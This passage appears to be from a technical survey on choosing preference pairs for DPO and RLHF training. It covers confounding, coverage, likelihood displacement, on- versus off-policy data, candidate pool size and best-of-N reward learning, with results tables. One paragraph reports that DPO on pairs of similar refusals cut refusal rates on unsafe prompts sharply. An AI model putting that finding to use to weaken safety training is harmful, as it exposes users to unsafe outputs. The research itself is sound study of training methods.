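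Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested a looser version of the idea without editing any responses. They looked for pairs with a large difference in reward but few differences overall, on the grounds that most of what distinguishes such responses should then be relevant. Their measure for a pair is

(σ(reward difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, the edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the log-probabilities come from the reference policy.

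One of their comparisons is close to a direct test of confounding. For each prompt, they paired a response from Mistral-7B with one from Gemma-2-9B, another open-weight model. In one dataset, a reward model picked the winners, about 70% of which came from Gemma. In another, they kept the same pairs but always labeled Gemma's response the winner, because Gemma is the stronger model. They trained two small Llama models with DPO and tested them on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The win rates below are corrected for length.

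| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Gemma against Mistral, reward model picks the winner | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always wins | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| The model's own responses, reward model picks the winner | 22.4% | 22.8% |

With fixed winners, the trained models picked up Gemma's stylistic traits, such as emojis. The relabeling changed exactly the conflicting pairs, where the response without Gemma's style was better. This also made those labels wrong by the reward model's standard, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of confounding from that of ordinary label errors.

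Across many training sets, Huang and Goyal's measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Considering both reward difference and distance therefore helps, but only slightly more than choosing similar responses. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that the remaining differences are the right ones, since a single added paragraph can make an answer both better and longer.

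### Coverage

Suppose the features do vary separately. The policy may still produce responses that the data barely include. Coverage measures this by comparing how often a policy produces a response with how often the response appears in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest such ratio:

C = largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all prompts and responses

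Here μ is the distribution that supplied the responses for labeling. An error in a response's reward matters in proportion to how often the policy produces that response, so if a response makes up 1% of the data and 20% of the policy's output, an error in its reward counts 20 times as much after training.

Global coverage requires a limit on C that holds for every possible policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Suppose the data come from the reference policy, which gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The global limit is 1/0.01, or 100. If the KL divergence can't exceed 0.5, a policy can give the third response a probability of at most about 0.22, so the local limit is about 22.

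Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for two-stage RLHF. Both methods start from the same labels and nominally the same objective, but they differ in where they apply the penalty for departing from the reference policy. RLHF samples responses from the current policy and penalizes any that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. The DPO loss compares the two policies only on responses in the dataset.

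The proof that DPO can fail uses three responses, but the data and the reference policy include only the first two. Suppose β is 1 and DPO underestimates the reward of each of these two by 0.1. The difference between their rewards is still right, so the policy fits the labels perfectly. But each response has only exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 10% must go to the third response. The reference policy never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy has the worst possible score on the objective.

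Reinforcement learning rules this out if the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The reference policy has zero KL divergence from itself, so the optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective. Its average reward can be at most 2R higher, so β times its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R. The optimal policy therefore stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, and only coverage of that region matters.

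The difference is smaller in practice. Language models give every response some probability, so the divergence can be large but not infinite. The guarantee for reinforcement learning also assumes that the labeled responses came from the reference policy, but many datasets contain responses from other models. A response can then be common under the reference policy but absent from the data, and the penalty does little to discourage it.

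New responses can therefore help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which adds to DPO a penalty computed on unlabeled samples from the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44% to 51% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, later tested HyPO on two models trained on UltraFeedback. For one, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 14.2% to 18.1%, but for the other it stayed at 27.9%. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but unlabeled samples provide no information about whether the new responses are good.

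### When both responses lose probability

Moving probability to responses outside the data can be correct. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses are evenly spaced along one feature and have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Annotators compare only the first two. If the reward is linear in the feature, their labels also determine the reward of the third. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives the third response 99%, so both compared responses should lose probability.

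Song and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The labels covered only the first 50, which didn't include the best response, but both reinforcement learning and DPO still raised the best response's probability. When they removed the shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of responses outside the data, although there was no basis for preferring them.

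Extrapolation can also go in the wrong direction. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less likely even though the training loss falls. In their simplest experiments, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 on average, from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

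The cause lies in how a network scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers and scores each possible next word based on how well the word's own list matches it. Training on a pair moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two words have in common cancels out.

A made-up example with a single number per word shows the effect. Let agreement be −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the representation toward agreement. If it moves by 1, each word's score changes by the word's own number:

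| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| No | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% |

"No" is now further ahead of "Never", as the label requires, but most of the lost probability went to the opposite answer, "Yes", which the labeled pair did not include.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal representations at each position. They add up the representations for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of similarity. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Edit distance didn't predict this drop, so two responses can share few words and still have representations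 that are too similar. Huang and Goyal's preference for a small edit distance therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' warning about similar pairs.

Displacement can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model they were about to train, and labeled refusals as better. The models already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of them. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the preferred response also raised them, but by less. Pairs from a varied set of other models didn't cause displacement either.

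DPO often improves general helpfulness despite displacement, presumably because the probability usually moves to other acceptable answers. Displacement is most dangerous when nearly all the pairs compare two good responses of the same kind and few compare a good response with the bad one developers want to prevent.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

On-policy responses come from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy responses come from other models, people, or a much earlier version of the same model. On-policy pairs compare responses the model actually produces, but developers have to generate and label them again for each new model, whereas they can reuse off-policy pairs.

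Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why repeated on-policy rounds could help. Training on a large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the intended one. The next batch includes more of the responses that matter, so its labels are more informative. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, on-policy DPO needs about C × log(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, where C is a related measure of coverage based on features. Any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs about C/ε² labels in the worst case.

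For a C of 10,000 and an ε of 0.1, this gives about 23,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants. The advantage can't persist for arbitrarily small errors, because noisy labels require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons even with perfect coverage. On-policy sampling avoids multiplying that number by a factor for the initial policy's poor coverage.

Experiments give a more mixed picture. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for up to two rounds. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and one automatic judge labeled both kinds of pair. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length:

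| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr, which had learned only by imitating good replies, less than half as much. After a round of off-policy training, however, a round with on-policy pairs helped Zephyr much more than a second off-policy round. Phi-2, the smallest model, did slightly better with off-policy pairs throughout.

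Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that diverse responses help in an early stage of training and high-quality ones help in a later stage. A simpler reading is that a weak model's own responses don't include the good answers it needs to learn. *InCo-DPO* (2025) supports this reading. Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, trained the base version of Mistral better than pairs from Mistral itself. But on-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already been trained extensively.

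The task matters as well. Li and Khashabi used DPO in every run and changed only the source of the responses, with one reward model labeling all the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs gave higher win rates in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but lower ones in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Overall, the two sources were nearly tied, and an equal mixture beat both with the same number of pairs:

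| UltraFeedback prompts | Tulu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The mixture also did best on a second dataset. However, Li and Khashabi generated the on-policy responses only once, from the starting model, so their experiments didn't test the repeated rounds in Kim and colleagues' theory. This may explain why on-policy pairs did less well here than in the two-round experiment.

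A small share of on-policy rejected responses can be enough when the preferred answers are good. Pan and colleagues mixed such responses into off-policy pairs. With high-quality preferred answers, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With poorer preferred answers, the gain was only about two points. They also tested fixed, high-quality preferred answers with every rejected response drawn from the current policy. They prove that, for small β, DPO then nearly reduces to imitating the preferred answers. The measured results on UltraFeedback were close, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation. On-policy rejected responses alone therefore add little information about which of the model's own responses are better.

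In Huang and Goyal's experiments, whether both responses came from the same model sometimes mattered more than which model produced them. Llama-3.2-1B reached 24.6% on AlpacaEval with pairs generated entirely by Gemma, and 22.8% with its own. But Llama-2-7B did clearly better with its own pairs, at 22.4% against 15.9%. Two responses from the same model tend to share its typical features, so the pair has fewer differences unrelated to quality that training could reinforce, even when it is off-policy.

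## How many responses per prompt should be compared?

The candidate pool is the set of responses that developers generate for a prompt and choose pairs from. Larger pools offer many more pairs but take more work to generate and read, and developers have chosen very different sizes.

### What published datasets do

Datasets that rely on human annotators often compare only two responses per prompt. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn, which typically gave about four comparisons per conversation. About a third of the comparisons drew on many more replies than annotators saw, because they used a system that generated several, usually 16, and showed only the one that an earlier reward model scored highest.

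Meta's developers chose pairs over other formats for *Llama 2* (2023) mainly because pairs let them cover more prompts. They still compared two responses per prompt in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but sometimes asked annotators to improve the winner, which added a third response that ranked above both. They also left pairs of similar responses out of training, keeping only pairs where annotators called the winner "better" or "significantly better". The Llama 2 results may explain this choice, since its helpfulness reward model correctly ordered 81% of the "significantly better" test pairs but only 55% of the pairs with a negligible difference.

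NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects extra labels for each pair of responses rather than comparing more responses per prompt. Three to five people judge each pair, and the developers average the three judgments that agree most.

Other datasets compare more responses per prompt. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 score four responses to each prompt, from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. They included models of different sizes from the same family so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality, which helps avoid confounding style with quality. *TaP* (2025) collected the most responses per prompt, from 65 models. That makes 2,080 pairs per prompt, so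 the developers sorted the responses into five clusters by meaning and kept one from each.

When people judge the responses, the amount they can read limits how many they can compare at once. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes NADA, a dataset for which seven scholars of Islamic thought compared models' answers. The researchers considered showing more than three long answers at once, but found this was too much for the scholars to read.

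| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Source of responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | Mostly models trained by imitation | 6 to 36 per prompt, 33,207 training prompts |
| HH-RLHF | 2 per turn | One model or two | 1 per turn, about 162,000 in all |
| Llama 2 | 2 | Two variants of the model | 1 per prompt, 1,418,091 in all |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4 of 17 models | Up to 6 per prompt, 340,025 in all |
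| Llama 3 | 2, sometimes with an edited third | Two different models | 1 or 3 per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 2 of 17 models | 1 per prompt, with 3 to 5 annotators |
| TaP | 65, cut to 5 | 65 models | Up to 10 per prompt |
| NADA | Usually 3, plus an expert's answer | Three models and the experts | 2.4 per prompt, 5,386 in all |

The number of pairs doesn't show which responses were compared with each other. In NADA, 91% of the pairs have an expert's answer as the winner, and a typical prompt has one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. Each rejected answer is compared only with the accepted one, so the labels contain no direct evidence about which rejected answer is worse. Evaluators preferred the model trained with these pairs in 28% of judgments and the model trained without them in 21%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The lack of a clear improvement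 may not be due to how the answers were paired, since the new pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data.

### Why InstructGPT kept a prompt's pairs together

InstructGPT used rankings because they were a faster way to collect comparisons. Its 33,207 prompts had 6 to 36 pairs each, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total before removing any ties. InstructGPT at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

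In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. If the pairs are shuffled together, one pass through the data trains the network on the same response up to eight times, in separate updates. The developers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element. The network then scores each response once, the loss is averaged over all the pairs, and the prompt contributes to only one update. This needed much less computation and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons.

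As Lambert points out, averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four, because it has 36 pairs instead of six.

### What a ranking is worth

Ranking four responses gives six pairs but only three independent score differences. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, the ranking puts A above C, so that label isn't a separate judgment. A single ranking also can't contain a loop, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, so it hides any inconsistency that separate comparisons might have revealed.

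Developers can also train on the ranking as a whole. As Lambert describes, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan set out this approach formally in 2023, using the Plackett-Luce model. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three responses:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

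With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In a longer ranking, the chance that one response ranks above another still follows that formula. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore gives the right scores with enough data, but it overstates how much information the pairs contain.

We can calculate how much more when the responses are equally good. In a ranking of nine, a response beats anywhere from zero to eight others with equal probability, so its number of wins has a variance of 6.7. If the eight comparisons were independent, the variance would be 2. The 36 pairs are therefore worth only 36 × 2/6.7, or about 11, independent labels. Training on the ranking as a whole does slightly better:

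| Responses ranked | Pairs | Independent differences | Worth in separate labels, split into pairs | Worth in separate labels, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

By this measure, a ranking of nine responses should get about three times the weight of a ranking of four. Counting every pair equally gives it six times the weight, while InstructGPT's averaging weights the two rankings equally. Using the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs gains only 6% for four responses and 14% for nine, which may be why splitting remains common.

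Whether rankings are efficient depends on whether annotators spend more time reading or judging. If they mostly read, ranking four responses together is worth 3.8 labels, while two separate pairs, which take the same amount of reading, are worth only 2. Separate pairs are better when judging takes most of the time, because sorting four responses can take five comparisons.

Judging several responses together may also make the scores more consistent. Cui and colleagues trained two reward models on UltraFeedback with different GPT-4 scores. When GPT-4 had scored all four responses at once, the reward model predicted 65.2% of human choices correctly on WebGPT, a set of comparisons that neither model had trained on. When GPT-4 had scored each response alone, the figure was 62.0%. But the joint scores also covered four aspects of quality separately, so the difference may not come from scoring responses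 together.

### More prompts or more pairs?

Labels on a second pair from the same prompt provide less new information than labels on a pair from a new prompt if people want somewhat different things from different prompts. Suppose a reward model has one weight to learn, and the right value varies between prompts with a variance of 1. Each label estimates the value for its own prompt with an error variance of 4, as it would for two closely matched responses that differ by 1 on the feature. With n prompts and m independent labels on each, the variance of the estimated average weight is

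(1 + 4/m) / n

Spreading 12,000 labels over 12,000 prompts gives a variance of 0.0004. Putting six labels on each of 2,000 prompts doubles the variance. So if prompts are free, one label per prompt is best, which supports Meta's choice for Llama 2.

If prompts also cost money and the total budget is fixed, the best number of labels per prompt in this example is twice the square root of the cost of a prompt (including its responses) divided by the cost of a label. That is two labels if the costs are equal and eight if a prompt costs 16 times as much as a label. NADA's experts spent about a year finding questions that models answered badly and writing better answers, so it makes sense to use each question for several pairs. For ordinary chat prompts, labels are more likely to be the main cost. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of its human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and the time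 at 10 seconds to five minutes.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined how many responses per prompt a reward model's test set should include when the labeling budget is fixed. It simulated noisy annotators who sorted the responses to each prompt through pairwise comparisons, and it varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The experiment measured how well a reward model's accuracy on the test set predicted the performance of policies that relied on it. More responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor when the policy picked the best of several responses, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. With reinforcement learning, there was no significant benefit. A reward model that will choose among many responses needs to be tested on many, but this experiment doesn't show that it needs to be trained on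 many.

More pairs of either kind can help little if their labels are poor. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small, carefully checked set barely improved the reward model. Yet a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

### The reward behind best-of-N pairs

Developers who generate many responses per prompt rarely label every pair. They usually pair the best response with one of the others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) did this with UltraFeedback, pairing the highest-scoring of four responses with a random lower-scoring one and using only one of the six possible pairs. *Dr. SoW* (2024) did the same with 32 responses per prompt, but limited the difference in length between the paired responses. Pairing the best response with the worst is also common.

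Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that the true reward always determines which response is best. They begin with a simplified design in which the rejected response is drawn at random, independently of the winner. As their earlier work showed, the Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and the fitted reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears as a winner and how often it appears as a loser.

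Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. For y to be the best of N, the other N − 1 responses must all be no better, which has a probability of F(y) to the power N − 1. If no single response is very common, the fitted reward is therefore

r(y) = (N − 1) × log F(y) + constant

This puts all responses in the right order, but the gaps between their fitted rewards depend only on their ranks. The best response gets the same fitted reward whether it is slightly or vastly better than the next. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the intended policy.

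If the responses come from the reference policy, substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by F(y) to the power (N − 1)/β. This is the same as generating 1 + (N − 1)/β responses and keeping the best. With β at 1, the trained policy matches best-of-N sampling. With four responses and β at 0.1, it matches best-of-31 sampling. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β, so a developer who changes only N also changes how strongly training favors the top responses.

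In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N responses as the winner, so it is always worse. Labels on a given pair therefore always agree, and only the limits of the reward model keep the fitted gaps finite. For reward models with bounded outputs, Pukdee and colleagues prove that these gaps approach those of the simplified designs as N grows. For best-against-random pairs, the average squared difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best-against-worst pairs, where the simplified design draws the loser separately as the worst of N, the difference shrinks exponentially. The approximation is rough for small N. When N is 2, a separate random draw beats the winner a third of the time, but the rejected response in the practical design never does.

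### Larger margins, narrower comparisons

Multiplying by N − 1 widens every margin, so larger errors can occur before the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order. The table uses the simplified designs and identifies responses by the percentage of the pool they match or beat:

| Responses compared | Best against random, N = 2 | Best against random, N = 8 | Best against worst, N = 2 | Best against worst, N = 8 |
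|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 90% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| 50% and 10% | 1.6 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 15.4 |

Pukdee and colleagues emphasize the "between mass", the share of the pool that lies between two responses in quality. The more responses lie between them, the faster their margin grows with N. Position also matters for best-against-random pairs. The last two rows both have 40% of the pool in between, but the lower pair's margin is nearly three times as large. Good responses end up close together, even though those are the ones a trained policy has to choose among.

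Larger values of N also concentrate the comparisons on fewer kinds of pair. The winner falls in the worse half of the pool only if all N responses do, which has a probability of 25% when N is 2 and 0.4% when N is 8. We can calculate the same kind of share for whole pairs in the practical designs:

| Design | Both in the better half | One in each half | Both in the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
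| N = 8, best against random | 43% | 57% | 0.4% |
| N = 8, best against worst | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |

As N grows, best-against-random pairs almost never compare two poor responses, and best-against-worst pairs almost never compare two poor responses or two good ones. As N grows further, the comparison graph approaches a star around the best response for best-against-random pairs, and a single link between the best and worst responses for best-against-worst pairs. The connectivity degree can therefore become very small. Pukdee and colleagues' lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with N, but their upper bound includes a term that doesn't depend on N, so the actual decline may be slower. In their experiments, the connectivity degree fell as N grew.

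They combine the two effects in a guarantee about accuracy. The error term is proportional to

1 / (N² × connectivity degree)

and shrinks as the number of labeled pairs grows. From this they recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful. The formula alone doesn't establish that rule, because extra labels shrink the error term by the same factor for every N. The evidence for it has to come from experiments.

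### Does a small N ever win?

Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on up to 131,072 synthetic pairs and tested them on pairs drawn evenly from all possible responses. With few training pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and with the most data it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. However, these tests used the simplified designs with separately drawn losers, which developers don't normally use. Drawing test pairs evenly also gives full weight to distinctions between poor responses, which are underrepresented in training pairs when N is large.

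No such crossover appeared with real text. The researchers generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a strong Skywork reward model to pick the winners and losers, and trained a linear reward model on the resulting pairs. Larger values of N were clearly better when there were few pairs, and smaller values matched but didn't surpass them when there were many. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when data were scarce and matched them when data were plentiful.

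Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test pairs didn't cover all responses evenly. Another possible explanation is that a linear reward model scores good and poor responses using the same features. It applies what it learns from good responses to poor ones, so it may not need many direct comparisons between poor responses.

Even without a crossover, a small N can be the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy. In the best-against-random runs, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The two designs have very different costs:

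| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons needed to find the winners | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The last row assumes that annotators find the winner by comparing two responses at a time. Each comparison eliminates one response, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues count only log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of matches. If every comparison takes the same effort, the design with N = 16 needs nearly four times as much labeling, which undercuts the advice to use a large N when labels are scarce. The advice holds when an annotator can pick the best of many responses almost as quickly as the better of two. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of images, which people can take in at a glance. A large N also makes sense when prompts,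 rather than labels, are scarce.

### Changing the mix of responses

Developers can also change which responses are in the pool. If between mass matters, they should add responses that fall between the ones they most need to tell apart. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with best-against-random pairs and N = 4. They made responses in a chosen band of quality more or less common, then trained a reward model on each version of the pool:

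| Data | Change that helped | Change that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Fewer middling responses | More high-scoring responses |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Fewer middling-to-good responses | More middling-to-good responses |

The clearest result is for safety, where adding mediocre responses widened the important gap between harmful and acceptable ones. The mathematics result fits less neatly, because removing middling responses helped even though the researchers advised including many nearly correct solutions for reasoning. They explain that the model was already strong, so its middling responses scored about as high as the correct answers in the test set. That is reasonable, but it means a developer has to know where the test responses fall in the pool before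 using the principle to choose which responses to add.

Adding more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three datasets, which suggests a simpler lesson. A pool made up almost entirely of good responses provides poor training data for a reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found something similar when training policies on pairs chosen from the responses of up to 30 models. The table shows the average improvement over four benchmarks:

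| Models in the pool | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 points |
| 15 largest | 1.7 points |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 points |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 points |

Responses from ten models of very different sizes worked better than responses from either group of 15 similar models, so variety mattered more than the number of responses. This comparison used only one rule for choosing pairs, and another rule might depend less on having weak responses available. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found little difference between policies trained on UltraFeedback responses from the highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring models, with 10,000 prompts for each group. Each group still contained several models, so the best response could be clearly better than a random lower-scoring one.

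Filtering can also provide variety. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that handles images and text, describes sampling responses from the developers' best in-house models, filtering them for differences in wording and meaning, and balancing their lengths. Annotators then compare several of them.

### From two responses to 400

A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, so it matters how pool size affects DPO directly. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model called Armorm, and trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

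| Responses per prompt | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.5% | 6.9% | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 15.1% | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 16.0% | 45.2% | 31.0% |

The first two columns show base models that the researchers had trained only to imitate good replies. Every run used one pair per prompt, so the gains from going from two responses to five came entirely from having more responses to choose from. These gains were large for three of the four models.

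When the best response was paired with the worst, generating more than five responses per prompt did not help further. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 46.9% with 20 responses, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The base version of Llama's win rate fluctuated without a clear trend as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, and the win rates of both Mistral models eventually declined.

To find out whether the winner or the loser was at fault, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They picked seven responses, namely the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. These make 21 possible pairs. Training each of the four models on each kind of pair gave 84 policies, none of which did worse than its starting model. A smaller check with Llama-3-8B-Instruct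 and 400 responses per prompt gave these win rates:

| Rejected response | Best response as winner | Winner 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 above | 28.4% | |

The problem came from using the worst response as the loser. Replacing it with one about two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate by seven points when the best response was the winner, and by 11 points with the other winner. But when the best response was the winner, any loser from the mean down to two standard deviations below it gave nearly the same result. Results were worse when the loser was at the very bottom or too close to the winner. This supports a weaker claim than the one made by Xiao and colleagues, who call the position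 two standard deviations below the mean crucial.

They attribute this to overfitting. Training on best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss of the six kinds of pair they tracked, but the resulting policies were worse than those trained with less extreme losing responses. They also argue mathematically that the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of responses until the loss is nearly flat and gives little signal. This argument doesn't apply directly to DPO, because its loss depends on the policy's probability ratios, which start out equal for every pair, rather than on the reward model's scores. A more important problem may be that the worst of several hundred responses often has a glaring defect. The policy can then learn to tell winners from losers by that defect alone, even though it would almost never have produced such a response.

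Xiao and colleagues apply this finding by choosing the best response in the whole pool as the winner and the worst of five random responses as the loser. They describe the worst of five as approximating two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. The method still works, as we would expect given how little the results vary in the middle of the table. Performance rose for all four models as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, performance rose and then leveled off.

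The gains are modest for the amount of generation involved. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from five responses per prompt to 400 and using a less extreme loser raised the win rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues also quote an earlier DPO result of 48.2% for the same model, obtained using the best and worst of five responses. The two five-response results differ by three points, nearly as much as the 3.9-point gain from the two changes combined.

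## Which pairs say the most about the final policy?

Pairing the best of many responses with a worse one requires a score for every response. Developers about to pay for their first labels may not have these scores, but they do have the responses and the reference policy's probabilities for them. They can use both to decide which pairs to send to annotators.

Statisticians call this kind of problem optimal experimental design. Han and colleagues apply it to preference training. Generating a response usually costs far less than labeling a pair, so they propose generating a large pool of candidates for each prompt and labeling only selected pairs. They choose all the pairs before labeling starts because this makes human annotation easier to organize. A design assigns each possible pair a share of the labels.

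### How much one label reveals

Fisher information measures how much labels reveal about unknown quantities. The information from separate labels adds up, and with one unknown and many labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a label's information is the matrix of products of the pair's feature differences, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025, *Reviving The Classics*).

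The two factors often conflict. The second is largest when the responses are closely matched, but responses with very different features often have very different rewards. Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of 1, so that the reward gap equals the feature difference:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
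| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

With a single feature, the most informative pair is far from a tie, but with many features, two responses can differ a lot and still be closely matched, for example if one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Such pairs score well on both factors. Shen and colleagues recommend them, as does *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025).

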